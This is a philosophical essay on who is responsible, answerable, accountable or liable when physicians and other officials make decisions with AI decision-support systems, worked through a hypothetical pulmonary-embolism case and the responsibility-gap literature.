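# Responsibility and answerability when people decide with AI: override, second opinions and accountability

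## What responsibility, answerability, accountability and liability mean

Physicians, judges and welfare officers now make some of their decisions with the help of an AI system. When such a decision harms someone, it can be unclear who, if anyone, is responsible. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when it seems that someone should be responsible for a harm but no one meets the conditions for being responsible. Ethicists and lawmakers have proposed two designs to prevent such gaps. One lets a person override the system, by rejecting or reversing its output. The other has a second person assess the case when the first person and the system disagree. Whether either design succeeds depends on what "responsible" means, and people use the word for at least four things: having made a decision, being able to give the reasons for it, deserving blame for it, and having to pay for the damage.

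### The lung-clot case

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) presents a hypothetical case, drafted with the help of clinical experts, that illustrates how the four concepts differ. A 75-year-old with a history of gastrointestinal bleeding and chronic kidney disease comes to an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a racing heart. A CT scan shows a small pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) in a small artery. Untreated, acute pulmonary embolism can kill as many as 30% of patients. The standard treatment is an anticoagulant such as heparin, which keeps the clot from growing but makes bleeding more likely, and this patient's risk of bleeding is already high. Some studies suggest that clots this small may not always need treatment in such patients, but the evidence is mixed, and clinical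 guidelines leave the choice to the physician.

The hospital in the story uses PE-TER, an AI system that recommends treatment for an embolism. Pozzi and colleagues invented it because they knew of AI systems that help diagnose an embolism but of none that chooses the treatment. They stipulate that it performs about as well as human clinicians and has been in routine use for over five years. PE-TER recommends a full dose of anticoagulant. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would give no drug and monitor the patient closely. The patient seems stable to her, and has told her of bad experiences with anticoagulants and a fear of bleeding. PE-TER bases its recommendation on the records and outcomes of similar patients, whom the paper describes as stable and "overall healthy". Those patients are an odd match for someone with kidney disease and past bleeding, which a reader may well take as a point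 in Dr Parker's favour. After seeing the recommendation, she might also choose a middle course, a short spell of anticoagulation with a lower bleeding risk.

PE-TER is a decision-support system, an AI system that gives a recommendation or score to a person who makes the decision. Many such systems output only a number or a warning. Pozzi and Jongsma's *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine* describes one that flags a high probability of a cardiac event in a 68-year-old whose physician suspects a less urgent stomach or bowel problem. The physician can compare that warning with her own estimate, but she cannot question the system about it. With a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, she can type in an objection, mention the kidney disease, and get back text that reads like a colleague's reasons. But that text may not describe what actually produced the recommendation, and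 the model has no medical licence that could be revoked and no money to compensate anyone.

Pozzi and colleagues leave the case before any outcome. Suppose Dr Parker follows PE-TER and the patient suffers a major bleed.

Dr Parker made the decision, since she prescribed the drug. PE-TER's output was one of the causes of the bleed, but causing an outcome is different from being morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect.

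Dr Parker can explain why a clot is dangerous and point to the system's record. But she may be unable to explain why the system favoured the full dose for this patient, because it is opaque, meaning that its user cannot see why it produced a given output.

Whom may others blame? Possibly nobody. Guidelines left the choice open, and bleeding is a known risk of a defensible treatment.

The hospital, its insurer or the manufacturer may have to pay, in some legal systems even if no one was careless.

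Now suppose she overrides PE-TER and the clot grows. This time she can explain all the reasoning behind her decision, because it was her own. It is still as unclear as before who is to blame and who should pay.

### Control and knowledge

A person is morally responsible for an action if she is open to praise or blame for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually hold that she must have had enough control over what she did and known enough about it, and that these two conditions are together sufficient.

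On one traditional view, having control over an act means being able to do otherwise. Harry Frankfurt attacked this view in 1969 with a story about two men, Jones and Black. Jones is considering an act, and Black will make him do it if he shows signs of backing out. Jones goes ahead on his own, so Black never steps in. It seems that Jones could not have done otherwise but is still responsible, although critics dispute whether the story leaves him no alternative. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza drew the idea of guidance control from such cases. A person has guidance control when her action comes from a process that is her own and responds to reasons, so that good enough reasons against the act could have led the process to a different result. Someone under hypnosis lacks it because she would do the same whatever the reasons were.

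The first reading concerns whether Dr Parker was able to refuse the recommendation, and the second concerns whether she reached her decision in a way that was sensitive to facts such as the patient's earlier bleeding. An override button makes refusal possible, which satisfies the first reading but only part of the second.

For the knowledge condition, the encyclopedia uses a man called John, who presses a wall button and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks an arm. Before anyone can blame John, it seems, he must have been aware of four things:

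- what he was doing (starting a treadmill with a person on it, and not switching on a light);
- its moral significance, or at least the features that made it wrong;
- its likely consequences;
- the existence of some alternative, such as leaving the button alone.

Philosophers disagree about the details of this list. Some say John must have foreseen a broken arm, others say he need only have foreseen that someone might get hurt, and some drop the fourth item.

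In the version of the case that ends in a bleed, Dr Parker easily meets most of these requirements. She knows that she is prescribing an anticoagulant, that it can cause bleeding, and that she could monitor instead. But she may not meet the second requirement. If the full dose was wrong for this patient because PE-TER gave the old bleeds too little weight, she may not have been able to see what made the prescription wrong.

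Ignorance is not always an excuse, though. If John threw away the operating booklet unread, or walked past a sign warning that the button starts the treadmill, most philosophers would say that his ignorance is his own fault. Dr Parker would be in a similar position if the hospital had given her information about which patients PE-TER had been tested on and she had never looked at it. Michael Zimmerman and others have argued that tracing blame back in this way would excuse many people we ordinarily blame. If blame requires awareness, John is to blame for discarding the booklet only if he knew at the time that he was doing wrong. If he didn't, we have to look for a still earlier act that he knew was wrong, and in many cases there won't be one.

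Opponents reply that the standard of awareness is too strict. A babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy and serves the wrong food seems blameworthy, even though she wasn't thinking of the allergy at the time. Others doubt that there is a separate knowledge condition at all. *Defending the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility* (Montminy, 2021) tries to answer that doubt. The lenient standard matters a good deal for decisions made with AI, because under the strict one a busy physician who never wondered about the system's limits would nearly always have an excuse. The argument that AI opens a responsibility gap starts from the same two conditions and holds that sometimes no one satisfies both.

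### One kind of responsibility or three

Control and knowledge are conditions for being responsible, but they do not determine what a responsible person is exposed to. Gary Watson distinguished two forms of responsibility in 1996, and Shoemaker (2011) argued for three in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*.

Attributability concerns character. An act or attitude is attributable to a person when it expresses who she is, so others may call her generous or cowardly because of it. Answerability concerns judgement, and others may assess the reasons she took to justify her action. Accountability, as Shoemaker uses the term, means being open to sanctions, including expressed resentment and public shaming, for flouting a demand that defines a relationship. According to a review of his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a person may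 therefore be responsible in one sense and not in another.

Shoemaker uses examples to distinguish attributability, answerability and accountability. In one, the mother of a serial killer still cares for her son although she judges him worthless. Shoemaker thinks her love reveals something about her, but that it would be pointless to ask her to justify it, so she has attributability without answerability. In another, Martha hints each year at the sort of anniversary present she would like, and each year her husband George misses the hints and gives her carnations, her least favourite flowers. She is quietly disappointed, and Shoemaker takes her to be holding George answerable. In the third, Martha discovers that George has had several affairs and swings a golf club at him, and Shoemaker takes her to be holding him accountable.

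Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. On her view, to blame someone is at least implicitly to demand that they justify themselves, and this demand makes sense only for things that reflect their judgements about what counts as a reason. These things include people's actions, most of their beliefs and fears, and many of their oversights, but not their height.

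Smith argues against each of the other two categories, attributability and accountability. Obsessive-compulsive disorder explains much of what a sufferer does, so it ought to count as attributable to her, yet we do not hold her responsible for it. Someone who calls Joe a disloyal friend for never visiting the hospital will take it back on learning that Joe has the disorder. Judgments of character therefore assume that the person can answer for the conduct. To argue against accountability as a separate category, Smith retells the anniversary story so that Martha finally loses patience and resentfully tells George that she hates carnations. Nothing about George or his conduct has changed, so her outburst cannot have moved him from one kind of responsibility to another. The affairs deserve a harsher response because they are a more serious failing.

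This is a good argument against defining accountability by the reaction that follows. It is weaker against Shoemaker's other criterion, the kind of demand that George broke, because infidelity and thoughtless presents break different kinds of demand whatever Martha does. Smith can only insist that the difference is one of degree. She grants that the conditions for responsibility might become stricter if the response were grave enough, such as eternal damnation. In *It's (almost) all about desert*, Rudy-Hiller finds the same issue beneath much of the wider debate. He argues that the most basic division is over the role that deserved harm should play in a theory of responsibility. Being answerable may be enough to make blame fair if blame is mainly a request for justification, but it is natural to ask for more if blame is a harm that its target must deserve.

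The two philosophers' views on Dr Parker are closer than their labels suggest. Neither thinks that being answerable is enough to make a person blameworthy. Smith says that an answerable person is open to criticism only if what she did violates a moral norm, and Dr Parker's reasons may show that she violated none.

Writers on medical AI need a more practical notion of answerability than Smith's. Pozzi and colleagues describe a clinician as answerable to patients when she reconstructs for them the reasons behind a course of treatment. In this sense, a person is answerable for a decision if others can rightly ask her for the reasons and she can give them and hear objections. Smith does not require the ability to give reasons on the spot. She holds that a person can be answerable for something even if that person never reflected on the reasons or has since forgotten them, as long as it is reasonable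 to expect the person to defend them. A physician who accepted an opaque recommendation and cannot explain it could thus be answerable by Smith's standard but not by the practical one.

### Accountability before a forum

Shoemaker and Smith concentrate on the person who acted. But a person is always "responsible to others for something", a phrase of Watson's that *Holding others responsible* takes as a starting point, and political scientists have paid more attention to those others. Bovens wrote *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) about the European Union, but his definition applies more widely. He treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court or a professional association. The actor must explain and justify her conduct. The forum can question her, both about the facts and about whether she acted properly,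 and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences.

Scholars disagree about whether the last element, the possibility of consequences, belongs in the definition. Bovens includes it because it separates being held to account from just supplying information. The consequences don't have to follow, and they may be informal, such as a ruined reputation. They may also come from somewhere other than the forum. In many countries, for example, an ombudsman cannot impose a formal sanction but is still effective in securing redress. A hospital that logs every PE-TER recommendation is transparent, but the log does not make it accountable if nobody examines it.

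Dr Parker has several possible forums, including the patient, a hospital review committee, her professional body and a court, and their powers differ. The patient can question her closely but can usually bring about consequences only by complaining to someone else. *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability*, the opening of a book on democratic government, divides the accountability relation into giving reasons, debate and consequences, and notes that these need not vary together. For example, a very full explanation can be followed by little debate and no consequences.

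Bovens's definition describes an arrangement between people and does not settle whether anyone deserves blame. A hospital director may have to explain an error to a regulator, and lose her job over it, even though she had no control over it and could not have known about it. A careless physician may never have to answer to a forum. For the purpose of judging harm, accountability therefore combines the philosophers' concern with blame and the political scientists' concern with answering to others. It means being open to blame, sanction or a duty of repair before others who may judge the decision.

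Answerability and accountability for harm also differ in timing. Dr Parker can give her reasons before the first dose, to a patient deciding whether to accept it or to a colleague who disagrees, and again after a bleed, but she can be held accountable for the bleed only once it has happened. Bovens calls accountability "in nature retrospective", but adds that the prospect of later judgement also shapes conduct beforehand. A professional body could discipline Dr Parker for carelessness that injured no one, but it would be judging her conduct rather than a harm. Accountability for harm also differs from what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls prospective responsibility, the duties that come with a role, such as her duty to keep watching a patient she has chosen not to treat.

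The difference in timing matters for second opinions. Two physicians who exchange reasons before treatment may reach a better decision, and one that they can justify to the patient, without settling who will bear the harm if it turns out badly. Pozzi and colleagues write that this kind of answerability "need not, but can ground accountability" when something has gone wrong.

Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear punishment, and it does not always require fault. Smith leaves liability out of her theory, noting that legal punishment may have its own conditions. Negligence depends on whether someone failed to take due care, whereas product liability can make a manufacturer pay for a defect without proof of carelessness. An insurer may end up paying for the patient's bleed even though it took no part in the decision, could give no medical reasons for it and did nothing wrong.

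## How AI can leave no one responsible for a decision

The case for a responsibility gap comes mainly from two papers about machines that act without waiting for a person to decide. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, wrote about machines that go on learning while they are in use. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, wrote about weapons that choose their own targets. Their reasoning, combined and stated for AI in general, has five premises:

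1. The harm calls for someone to be responsible for it.
2. The machine cannot be responsible.
3. A person can be responsible only if she had enough control over what happened and knew enough about it.
4. The developers could not foresee the output that led to the harm.
5. The user could neither control that output nor understand it.

If all five premises are true and there is nobody else to consider, then no one is responsible for a harm that someone ought to be responsible for. The words "calls for" matter in the first premise because it would contradict the conclusion if it meant that someone actually is responsible.

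### Learning machines and autonomous weapons

Matthias starts from ordinary devices. A manufacturer specifies how a device will behave, and the operating manual gives the operator enough control to be responsible for the results. If a man burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Machine learning disrupts this division of responsibility. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how hard each stretch was, and uses them to pick its route. The rover drives into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there, and the programmer can reply that his algorithm was sound and that the rover was relying on data it had gathered after landing. If the machine contains a neural network, the programmer cannot read what it has learned directly, because the information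 is spread across many numerical weights. He can only run test cases and watch the output.

One of the paper's examples is a system that looks for lung-cancer cells in needle biopsies. Its makers have accepted more false alarms in return for fewer missed cancers, and a false alarm can cost a patient money and cause great distress. In a footnote, Matthias rejects the idea of having a pathologist check each result and take responsibility for it, because the system is meant for places that have no pathologist and would be unnecessary if one were always available. His argument therefore does not directly cover decision-support systems, where a physician is present and makes the decision.

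Sparrow provides most of the support for the first two premises. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender, which would be a war crime if a pilot did it. The programmers are not to blame unless they were negligent. They may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and a weapon that can choose will sometimes make choices they did not predict. Sparrow compares the programmers to parents whose children have left home. The commanding officer sent the aircraft into battle but did not pick the target. Nobody can punish the aircraft, because punishment requires it to suffer in a way that would make us feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't control them but understand too little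 to be responsible themselves.

Sparrow argues that a just war requires someone to be responsible for decisions to kill. On this view, killing people when no one can be responsible for the decision treats them like vermin, and their relatives have a right to know who was responsible and why. The argument is powerful when applied to deliberate killing, but it doesn't carry over unchanged to a hospital, where the staff are trying to help the person who is harmed.

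### The deferential radiologist

Sparrow thought that requiring a human operator to approve every attack would solve the problem for a while, until combat became too fast for people to keep up. He also saw that a version of the problem arises even when a person makes the final decision. For example, a fighter pilot may have to rely on a display in which an AI system has marked other aircraft as friend or foe. If the marking is wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot is responsible for shooting.

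*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) gives a medical case of this kind, called the deferential radiologist. A radiologist looks at a patient's X-ray and thinks a tumour may be malignant. An AI system, which is less biased than human radiologists and detects malignancy more accurately, reports with high confidence that the tumour is benign. The radiologist may have disagreed with the system several times before and been wrong. He defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy, though he would have stood by his own opinion if there had been no AI system. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies because treatment was delayed.

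When a person makes the final decision, the first four premises still hold, but the fifth is weaker. Although the radiologist did not control the system's output, he controlled what happened next, since he could have recommended the biopsy. But he did not know, and had no sign, that this scan was one of the system's rare errors. The developers of such systems may not know either. Lang and colleagues describe a system for reading mammograms, built with 91,000 images whose diagnoses doctors already knew. Its developers could measure how often it erred on new images but could not tell why it labelled a particular one as cancer.

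The example shows a responsibility gap only if it was reasonable for the radiologist to defer to the AI, which is why the case includes the system's better record and his own past mistakes. Many readers will feel that he should have recommended the biopsy anyway, because he suspected cancer and an unnecessary biopsy is usually a smaller harm than a missed tumour. If they are right, he was careless and is to blame, and there is no gap. Even if deferring was reasonable, Lang and colleagues accept that he may have failed in some ordinary duty, such as seeking further advice, and the gap is whatever responsibility remains after that. They find it strange that he should bear all the blame for joint work merely because the AI cannot bear any. This is a fair complaint, but they seem to assume that blame comes in a fixed amount, so that someone else has to bear the part the AI cannot.

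### Four kinds of gap

So far this section has been about the lack of someone to blame, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) call the culpability gap in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. Their example is a self-driving car, which depends on a driver, a carmaker, several software companies, data from other drivers, and the agencies that regulate traffic and license drivers. After an avoidable crash, each party may have a good excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also distinguish three other gaps, and they think responsibility gaps can arise even when a system does not learn.

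The moral accountability gap has a confusing name, because it concerns explanation and is closer to a gap in answerability. A doctor who uses an opaque diagnostic system may be unable to explain her diagnosis to the patient. The gap also arises because companies keep their systems secret to protect them from competitors, and because long chains of decisions make it hard for the people involved to see what their own part was.

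When the people who owe an explanation are public officials, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci speak of a public accountability gap, using Bovens's definition of accountability before a forum. Officials who used to decide individual cases in person have lost much of their discretion to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private firms and whom citizens cannot easily question. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*, which describes contractors who could not or would not explain the errors of systems that some American states used to allocate welfare benefits.

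The active responsibility gap exists when people who build or use AI don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or are unable or unwilling to fulfil it. One example is a manager of a technology company who sincerely believes that her product's effects on privacy are not her responsibility. Another is a soldier who knows the laws of war but lacks the training, or the strength to resist pressure, needed to use a new weapon lawfully.

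Only the culpability gap fits the usual definition of a responsibility gap. The others can exist before anyone is harmed, and with an active responsibility gap someone may even be to blame, since the manager's indifference is arguably a fault. The gaps also need different remedies. If the radiologist's system clearly explained its output, he might be able to tell the family why he skipped the biopsy and still have a good excuse.

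### No one to blame, or too many candidates

The people who built, tested, sold and bought the system all had some part in the radiologist's decision. In *Diffused responsibility*, Bleher and Braun (2022) argue that using AI in hospitals leads first of all to diffusion, where responsibility could go to several people. They discuss a "digital tumour board", a system that scores treatments for breast cancer by comparing a patient with earlier ones. Suppose it recommends surgery for a woman whose health makes surgery risky. Her physician disagrees but follows the recommendation because, in the physician's experience, the system has always been right. The patient suffers serious harm. The physician, the hospital and the software company could each be responsible. German hospitals have a version of this problem without AI, since the attending physician, the medical director, the hospital or all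 of them may be held responsible for a bad outcome.

In a case of diffusion, a thorough investigation might find an engineer who ignored a warning, or several people who share the blame, whereas in a gap it would find that nobody met the conditions for responsibility. Victims may not notice the difference, because in both cases everyone they ask can refer them to someone else. Diffusion also has its own danger, because when many people could act, each may feel too little responsibility to do so. Psychologists call this the bystander effect.

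Bleher and Braun think responsibility gaps result from badly managed diffusion of responsibility and can therefore be avoided. Schulzke takes a similar approach to weapons in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, arguing against Sparrow that the military chain of command solves the problem. Both proposals are convincing when the problem is that nobody has settled who does what. They are less convincing in another case Bleher and Braun describe, where the tumour board works as designed and its users make no mistake, but biased historical data lead to worse recommendations for some groups of patients. A hospital can decide in advance who must deal with such an error, but this doesn't make that person any better able to foresee it.

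### Whether control and understanding are necessary

Daniel Tigard denies that AI creates any responsibility gap. According to Bleher and Braun, one of his examples is that we commonly hold pet owners responsible for the damage their animals do, even when the owners had no direct control over the animal and could not have foreseen the harm. If we are right to hold them responsible, the third premise is too strict.

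The dog example best supports a duty to pay. An owner who took every precaution may still owe a visitor's medical bills after her dog bites him, but it is much less clear that she deserves blame. Someone who believes in a responsibility gap can accept the example and reply that it concerns only liability.

According to Giubilini's *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* (2025), Tigard's other argument is that AI is not significantly more opaque than unaided human judgement. People act on biases they don't know they have, and others still hold them responsible. The philosopher Alex London has made a related point about medicine, that physicians often document their overall impression of a patient poorly and routinely prescribe drugs whose workings nobody fully understands.

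Lang and colleagues answer that these comparisons assume the existing opacity is unproblematic. A person who worries about the radiologist's AI system may worry just as much about a colleague's unexplained hunch, in which case the comparison exposes a double standard but does not remove the gap. Another reason human opacity does not excuse machine opacity is that an AI system's output does not belong to anyone in the way a hunch does. Others can question the person who had the hunch, and that person may have been careless in forming it.

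London's remark about drugs is harder to answer, since a drug isn't a person either. When a patient dies of a rare reaction to a well-tested drug, we ask whether the doctor had good evidence for prescribing it. If she did, we don't usually feel that a culprit is missing. So opacity alone doesn't create a responsibility gap, because there must also be some reason to think that someone should be blamed for the harm.

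### Responsibility for choosing the system

Another reply to the fifth premise is that nobody forces users to rely on something they can't understand. Köhler and colleagues, in a 2017 chapter that Giubilini cites, treat opacity as one more fact people should consider before deciding to use a system. On this view, whoever chooses an opaque tool is responsible for what follows. Ezio Di Nucci similarly argues that a person who delegates a task remains responsible for it. If hospital staff let a computer allocate scarce resources by a weighted lottery, they are as responsible for the result as if they had thrown darts at a weighted board.

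Sparrow's paper gives this reply some support. He grants that a weapon that is merely hard to predict may be similar enough to long-range artillery for the commander to remain responsible. Whoever fires a shell accepts the risk that it will miss, and is responsible if it does. Sparrow thinks the commander's responsibility disappears only when the weapon really chooses its own targets. A system that classifies X-rays does not choose in that demanding sense, so it is closer to the artillery than to the child soldier. An argument that its users are not responsible therefore has to rely on Matthias's points about prediction and understanding.

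Lang and colleagues object that the radiologist's case differs from that of the staff with the dartboard. The staff had already decided to allocate resources by weighted chance, and the computer only carried out that decision. The radiologist was still deciding and took the system's output as evidence. They add that many people besides the user helped cause the outcome.

I think a more serious problem for Köhler and colleagues' reply is the difference between being responsible for a choice and being to blame for it. Suppose a hospital tests a system carefully and finds that it misses fewer cancers than its radiologists do. The staff are responsible for adopting it, but they have done nothing wrong, so it's hard to see how they could be to blame for each later error. Lang and colleagues accept that clinicians who adopt such a system knowingly give up some insight into the basis of their diagnoses.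 But they point out that clinicians who refuse it remain exposed to human error and bias, so either choice leaves them ignorant of something. Köhler and colleagues' reply is strongest when a hospital adopts a system carelessly, for instance by buying one that nobody has tested on patients like its own.

### Whether a gap would be a bad thing

Peter Königs asked in the title of a 2022 paper what the problem with responsibility gaps is. The question challenges the first premise, because people already live with harms for which nobody is to blame. Matthias himself gives the example of a technician who steers a Mars vehicle by remote control in a sandstorm, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost. Simpson and Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare AI failures to the collapse of a bridge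 that engineers built with all reasonable care. They would accept some failures without a culprit, provided that the technology reduces the total risk, keeps the risk to each person as small as possible, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some responsibility gaps are acceptable, but they see several problems. Victims may be less likely to receive compensation. People who can regularly avoid blame have less reason to take care. People angry about a harm may have no proper target and look for a scapegoat. The first problem seems the easiest to avoid, since an insurer can pay even if no one is to blame. The loss of incentive is more serious, because a developer who expects opacity to serve as an excuse has little reason to make the next system less opaque.

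They also doubt that the comparison with bridges settles which gaps are acceptable, because engineers have established standards of care for bridges, while lawyers are still debating what reasonable care in designing or using AI would be. Lang and colleagues similarly object to the idea that a doctor who follows the accepted standard of care has done no wrong. They argue that a profession's tolerance of an error rate does not show that the rate is morally acceptable. For example, one could declare a cancer test acceptable if it is right 97.5% of the time, just as a factory may be allowed to deliver batches in which 2.5% of the goods are defective, but this would not settle whether that many wrong results are morally acceptable.

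John Danaher goes further than Königs and argues that a gap can be welcome when a choice is tragic, meaning that moral demands conflict and every option fails one of them. If two patients need the only free ventilator, whoever chooses between them may carry the burden for years, and it could be a relief to leave the choice to a machine. Danaher recognises that people can instead accept responsibility for such choices and live with the consequences. Lang and colleagues, who build on his work in their own proposal for filling the gap, note that the radiologist's choice had a tragic outcome but was not tragic in this sense. He was deciding without knowing whether the tumour was malignant, and his duties did not conflict. Danaher's argument therefore gives the patient's family no reason to welcome a gap.

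### Answering without being at fault

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that when AI causes harm, too many people are responsible rather than none. By responsibility he means answerability, which on his account does not require fault. A person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. His main example is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. Everyone who drives has an obligation to guard against hitting people, so this driver owes the parents an answer, even if he can only say that he did his best and the accident was beyond his control. Someone who opens a door and breaks a vase that happened to stand behind it owes no answer, in Kiener's view, because she had no obligation to guard against breaking vases.

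The argument for this draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that when we fail to do what we had reason to do, that reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who fails to take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. For the lorry driver, the next best thing is to acknowledge his part in the death and assure the parents that he took care. Dismissing it as bad luck that had nothing to do with him would show them disrespect. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of such cases but admits that the argument is not conclusive.

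When AI is involved, many people may meet Kiener's condition for answerability. He imagines Carol, who designed software that speeds up a car when the road looks clear, and Dan, who bought the car tyres that grip poorly in the wet. One foggy day the sensors misread a brief gap in the fog as a clear road, the car accelerates, and the tyres don't grip well enough to prevent a crash. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, but Carol and Dan are both answerable for all of it. A person who contributed less may have a weaker duty to answer, but she still has one. Answerability isn't a fixed quantity divided among those involved, so the AI's inability to answer doesn't leave a share that no one holds.

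This is a good reply to anyone who fears that nobody will have to answer for a decision, but it does not close the culpability gap. Kiener himself explains that a person who is answerable in his sense can avert blame by showing that she took due care. If Carol and Dan both show this, the family will have an answer from each of them but no one to blame. Kiener has in effect replaced the conditions in the third premise with weaker ones, which suit a less demanding kind of responsibility. Some philosophers would reject even those. Shoemaker, for example, denies that the lorry driver is answerable, because running over the child did not reflect the driver's judgement.

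Giubilini argues that both sides of the debate over whether AI creates a responsibility gap depend on prior views about what doctors owe their patients. Suppose an AI system misses an early skin cancer, and the doctor who relied on it explains that it diagnoses more accurately than she does. If we accept this answer and conclude that there is no gap, we are treating her responsibility as a duty to answer to patients, professional bodies and courts. If we still see a gap, we must think that doctors owe more than using the more accurate tool, perhaps a minimum level of accuracy that the tool does not reach.

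Giubilini does not take a side, but his analysis poses a problem for those who believe in a responsibility gap. If the doctor owed her patient no more than she gave, it is unclear why anyone should be to blame for the missed cancer. If she owed more, either she could have given it and is to blame, or the health system is to blame for allowing her too little time.

The best way out of this difficulty is to name duties that a doctor normally has but cannot fulfil when she relies on an opaque system. Among those that Lang and colleagues list are foreseeing for which patients the system will go wrong, explaining to them how it reached its recommendation, and making sure that it doesn't repeat an error. Nobody can blame her for not doing the impossible, and a more accurate system would not fulfil these duties for her. How much is lost depends on how well doctors fulfilled them before. London's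 point about undocumented clinical impressions is a reason not to overstate the loss, but a radiologist who misses a tumour without AI can at least go back to the scan, try to work out what misled him and watch for it next time.

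## What it takes to give reasons for an AI-assisted decision

Suppose Dr Parker accepts PE-TER's recommendation and prescribes the full dose of anticoagulant. The patient, who has bled before and fears bleeding again, asks her why. Dr Parker is answerable for the prescription only if she can take part in the conversation that follows.

### How an exchange of reasons works

The exchange begins with a question from someone entitled to ask it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Coeckelbergh (2020) argues that people have this entitlement because the decision affects them. He shares the worry that users of opaque AI know too little about what they are doing, but he also worries that they cannot explain their decisions to the people affected. One of his examples is a judge who relies on a machine-learning system and cannot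 explain why it recommends a longer prison term. She lacks knowledge she needs to act responsibly, and she also fails the prisoner, who can rightly demand an explanation from her. If the affected person cannot ask, someone else may ask on their behalf.

A colleague can also be entitled to ask for reasons, but on different grounds. In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2022) treat two physicians who assess the same case with equal care as peers whose opinions carry equal weight. When they disagree, each should become less confident, and the physician in charge may not dismiss the other's view without justifying herself.

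The reasons for a decision have to apply to the particular patient. "An embolism can kill you" is true of anyone with a clot in the lung, but it doesn't explain why someone with a small clot, kidney disease and a history of bleeding should get the full dose. In *The Deception of Certainty*, Funer (2022) describes a gap between medical statistics, which summarise many patients, and the individual, who may be an outlier. In his example, Covid-19 vaccination in 2021, some people were satisfied with the probabilities of protection and side effects. Others wanted to know what those figures meant for them, and a physician could help them only if she could explain where the figures came from and why she had reached her judgement.

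The patient might then object. They might dispute a fact, such as how bad the last bleed was, or accept the facts and argue that such a small clot doesn't justify the danger. Some objections concern what matters to the patient. Pozzi and colleagues point out that PE-TER's recommendation and Dr Parker's original plan can both count as cautious, since one guards against the clot and the other against a bleed. Another scan would not settle which risk the patient should take.

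Dr Parker can then explain why the objection fails, look for more evidence, or change the decision, perhaps to a short course of the drug. She and the patient need not agree, but if nothing the patient said could have made a difference, she was only announcing a decision rather than giving reasons for it.

None of this requires a complete account of how she reached her view. Kempt and Nagel note that medical experts explain a diagnosis by citing evidence and theory, and nobody expects them to describe what happened in their brains. Coeckelbergh likewise thinks we should probably not ask more of people who use AI than of anyone else, since people normally select the part of an explanation that their listener needs. He sees explaining as a task for humans, and thinks an AI system has to be transparent enough to help them do it. He also recommends asking the people whom a system will affect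 what kind of explanation they want. In high-frequency trading and some military uses, decisions are made so fast that it is always too late to ask "Why?", and he thinks society should consider whether to allow that much automation in these areas.

### Reasons about the case, the system and the procedure

Dr Parker could give the patient three quite different answers:

- "Your clot is in a small artery, but your heart is racing, and I think the clot is a greater danger to you than a bleed." This is a reason about the case.
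- "The system has been in use here for five years and does about as well as our specialists." This is a reason for relying on the system.
- "I examined you, ran the system on today's results and considered its recommendation before deciding." This is a reason about the procedure.

The answer about procedure is useful against a charge of carelessness, so a review committee may care about it a great deal. It is of little use to the patient, because Dr Parker could have taken the same steps, then refused the recommendation, and given an equally good account of them.

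*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026) gives procedure a larger role. It argues that more information about a system may not end a conflict between the system and a physician, and that hospitals need a structured way to handle such conflicts. It also warns against leaving the choice to patients who are not equipped to assess either side. A good procedure helps when there are no more reasons to give. But Kempt and Nagel distinguish between resolving a disagreement, which takes reasons, and merely deciding it in favour of one side. A rule that always favours the system, or always favours the physician, would only decide the disagreement.

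Most of the philosophical dispute concerns the answer about the system. If a system's good record is reason enough to follow its recommendation, opacity matters much less than Coeckelbergh and Funer suppose.

### Whether a good track record is enough

Alex London argues that accuracy matters more than explanation, and cites drugs that nobody fully understands. Funer reports the examples of aspirin, which doctors prescribed for a long time with only a rudimentary idea of how it worked, and lithium, which they still understand poorly. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a theory that fits this view, called computational reliabilism. They hold that a physician is justified in believing a system's output if there are good indications that the system is reliable, even if she can't see how it works.

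Kempt and Nagel reply that a track record is a "global argument". It supports the system's outputs in general but does not address the particular disagreement. If a colleague told Dr Parker to give the full dose and, when asked why, said only "I'm usually right", Dr Parker would not consider that an answer.

The comparison with drugs also supports London less than it first appears to. A psychiatrist who prescribes lithium may not know how it works in the body, but she can say why she is prescribing it to this patient, by describing the illness, the earlier treatments that failed and the tests that make the drug seem safe enough. With PE-TER, Dr Parker may not know what connects the patient's condition to the choice of treatment, which is what the patient is asking about.

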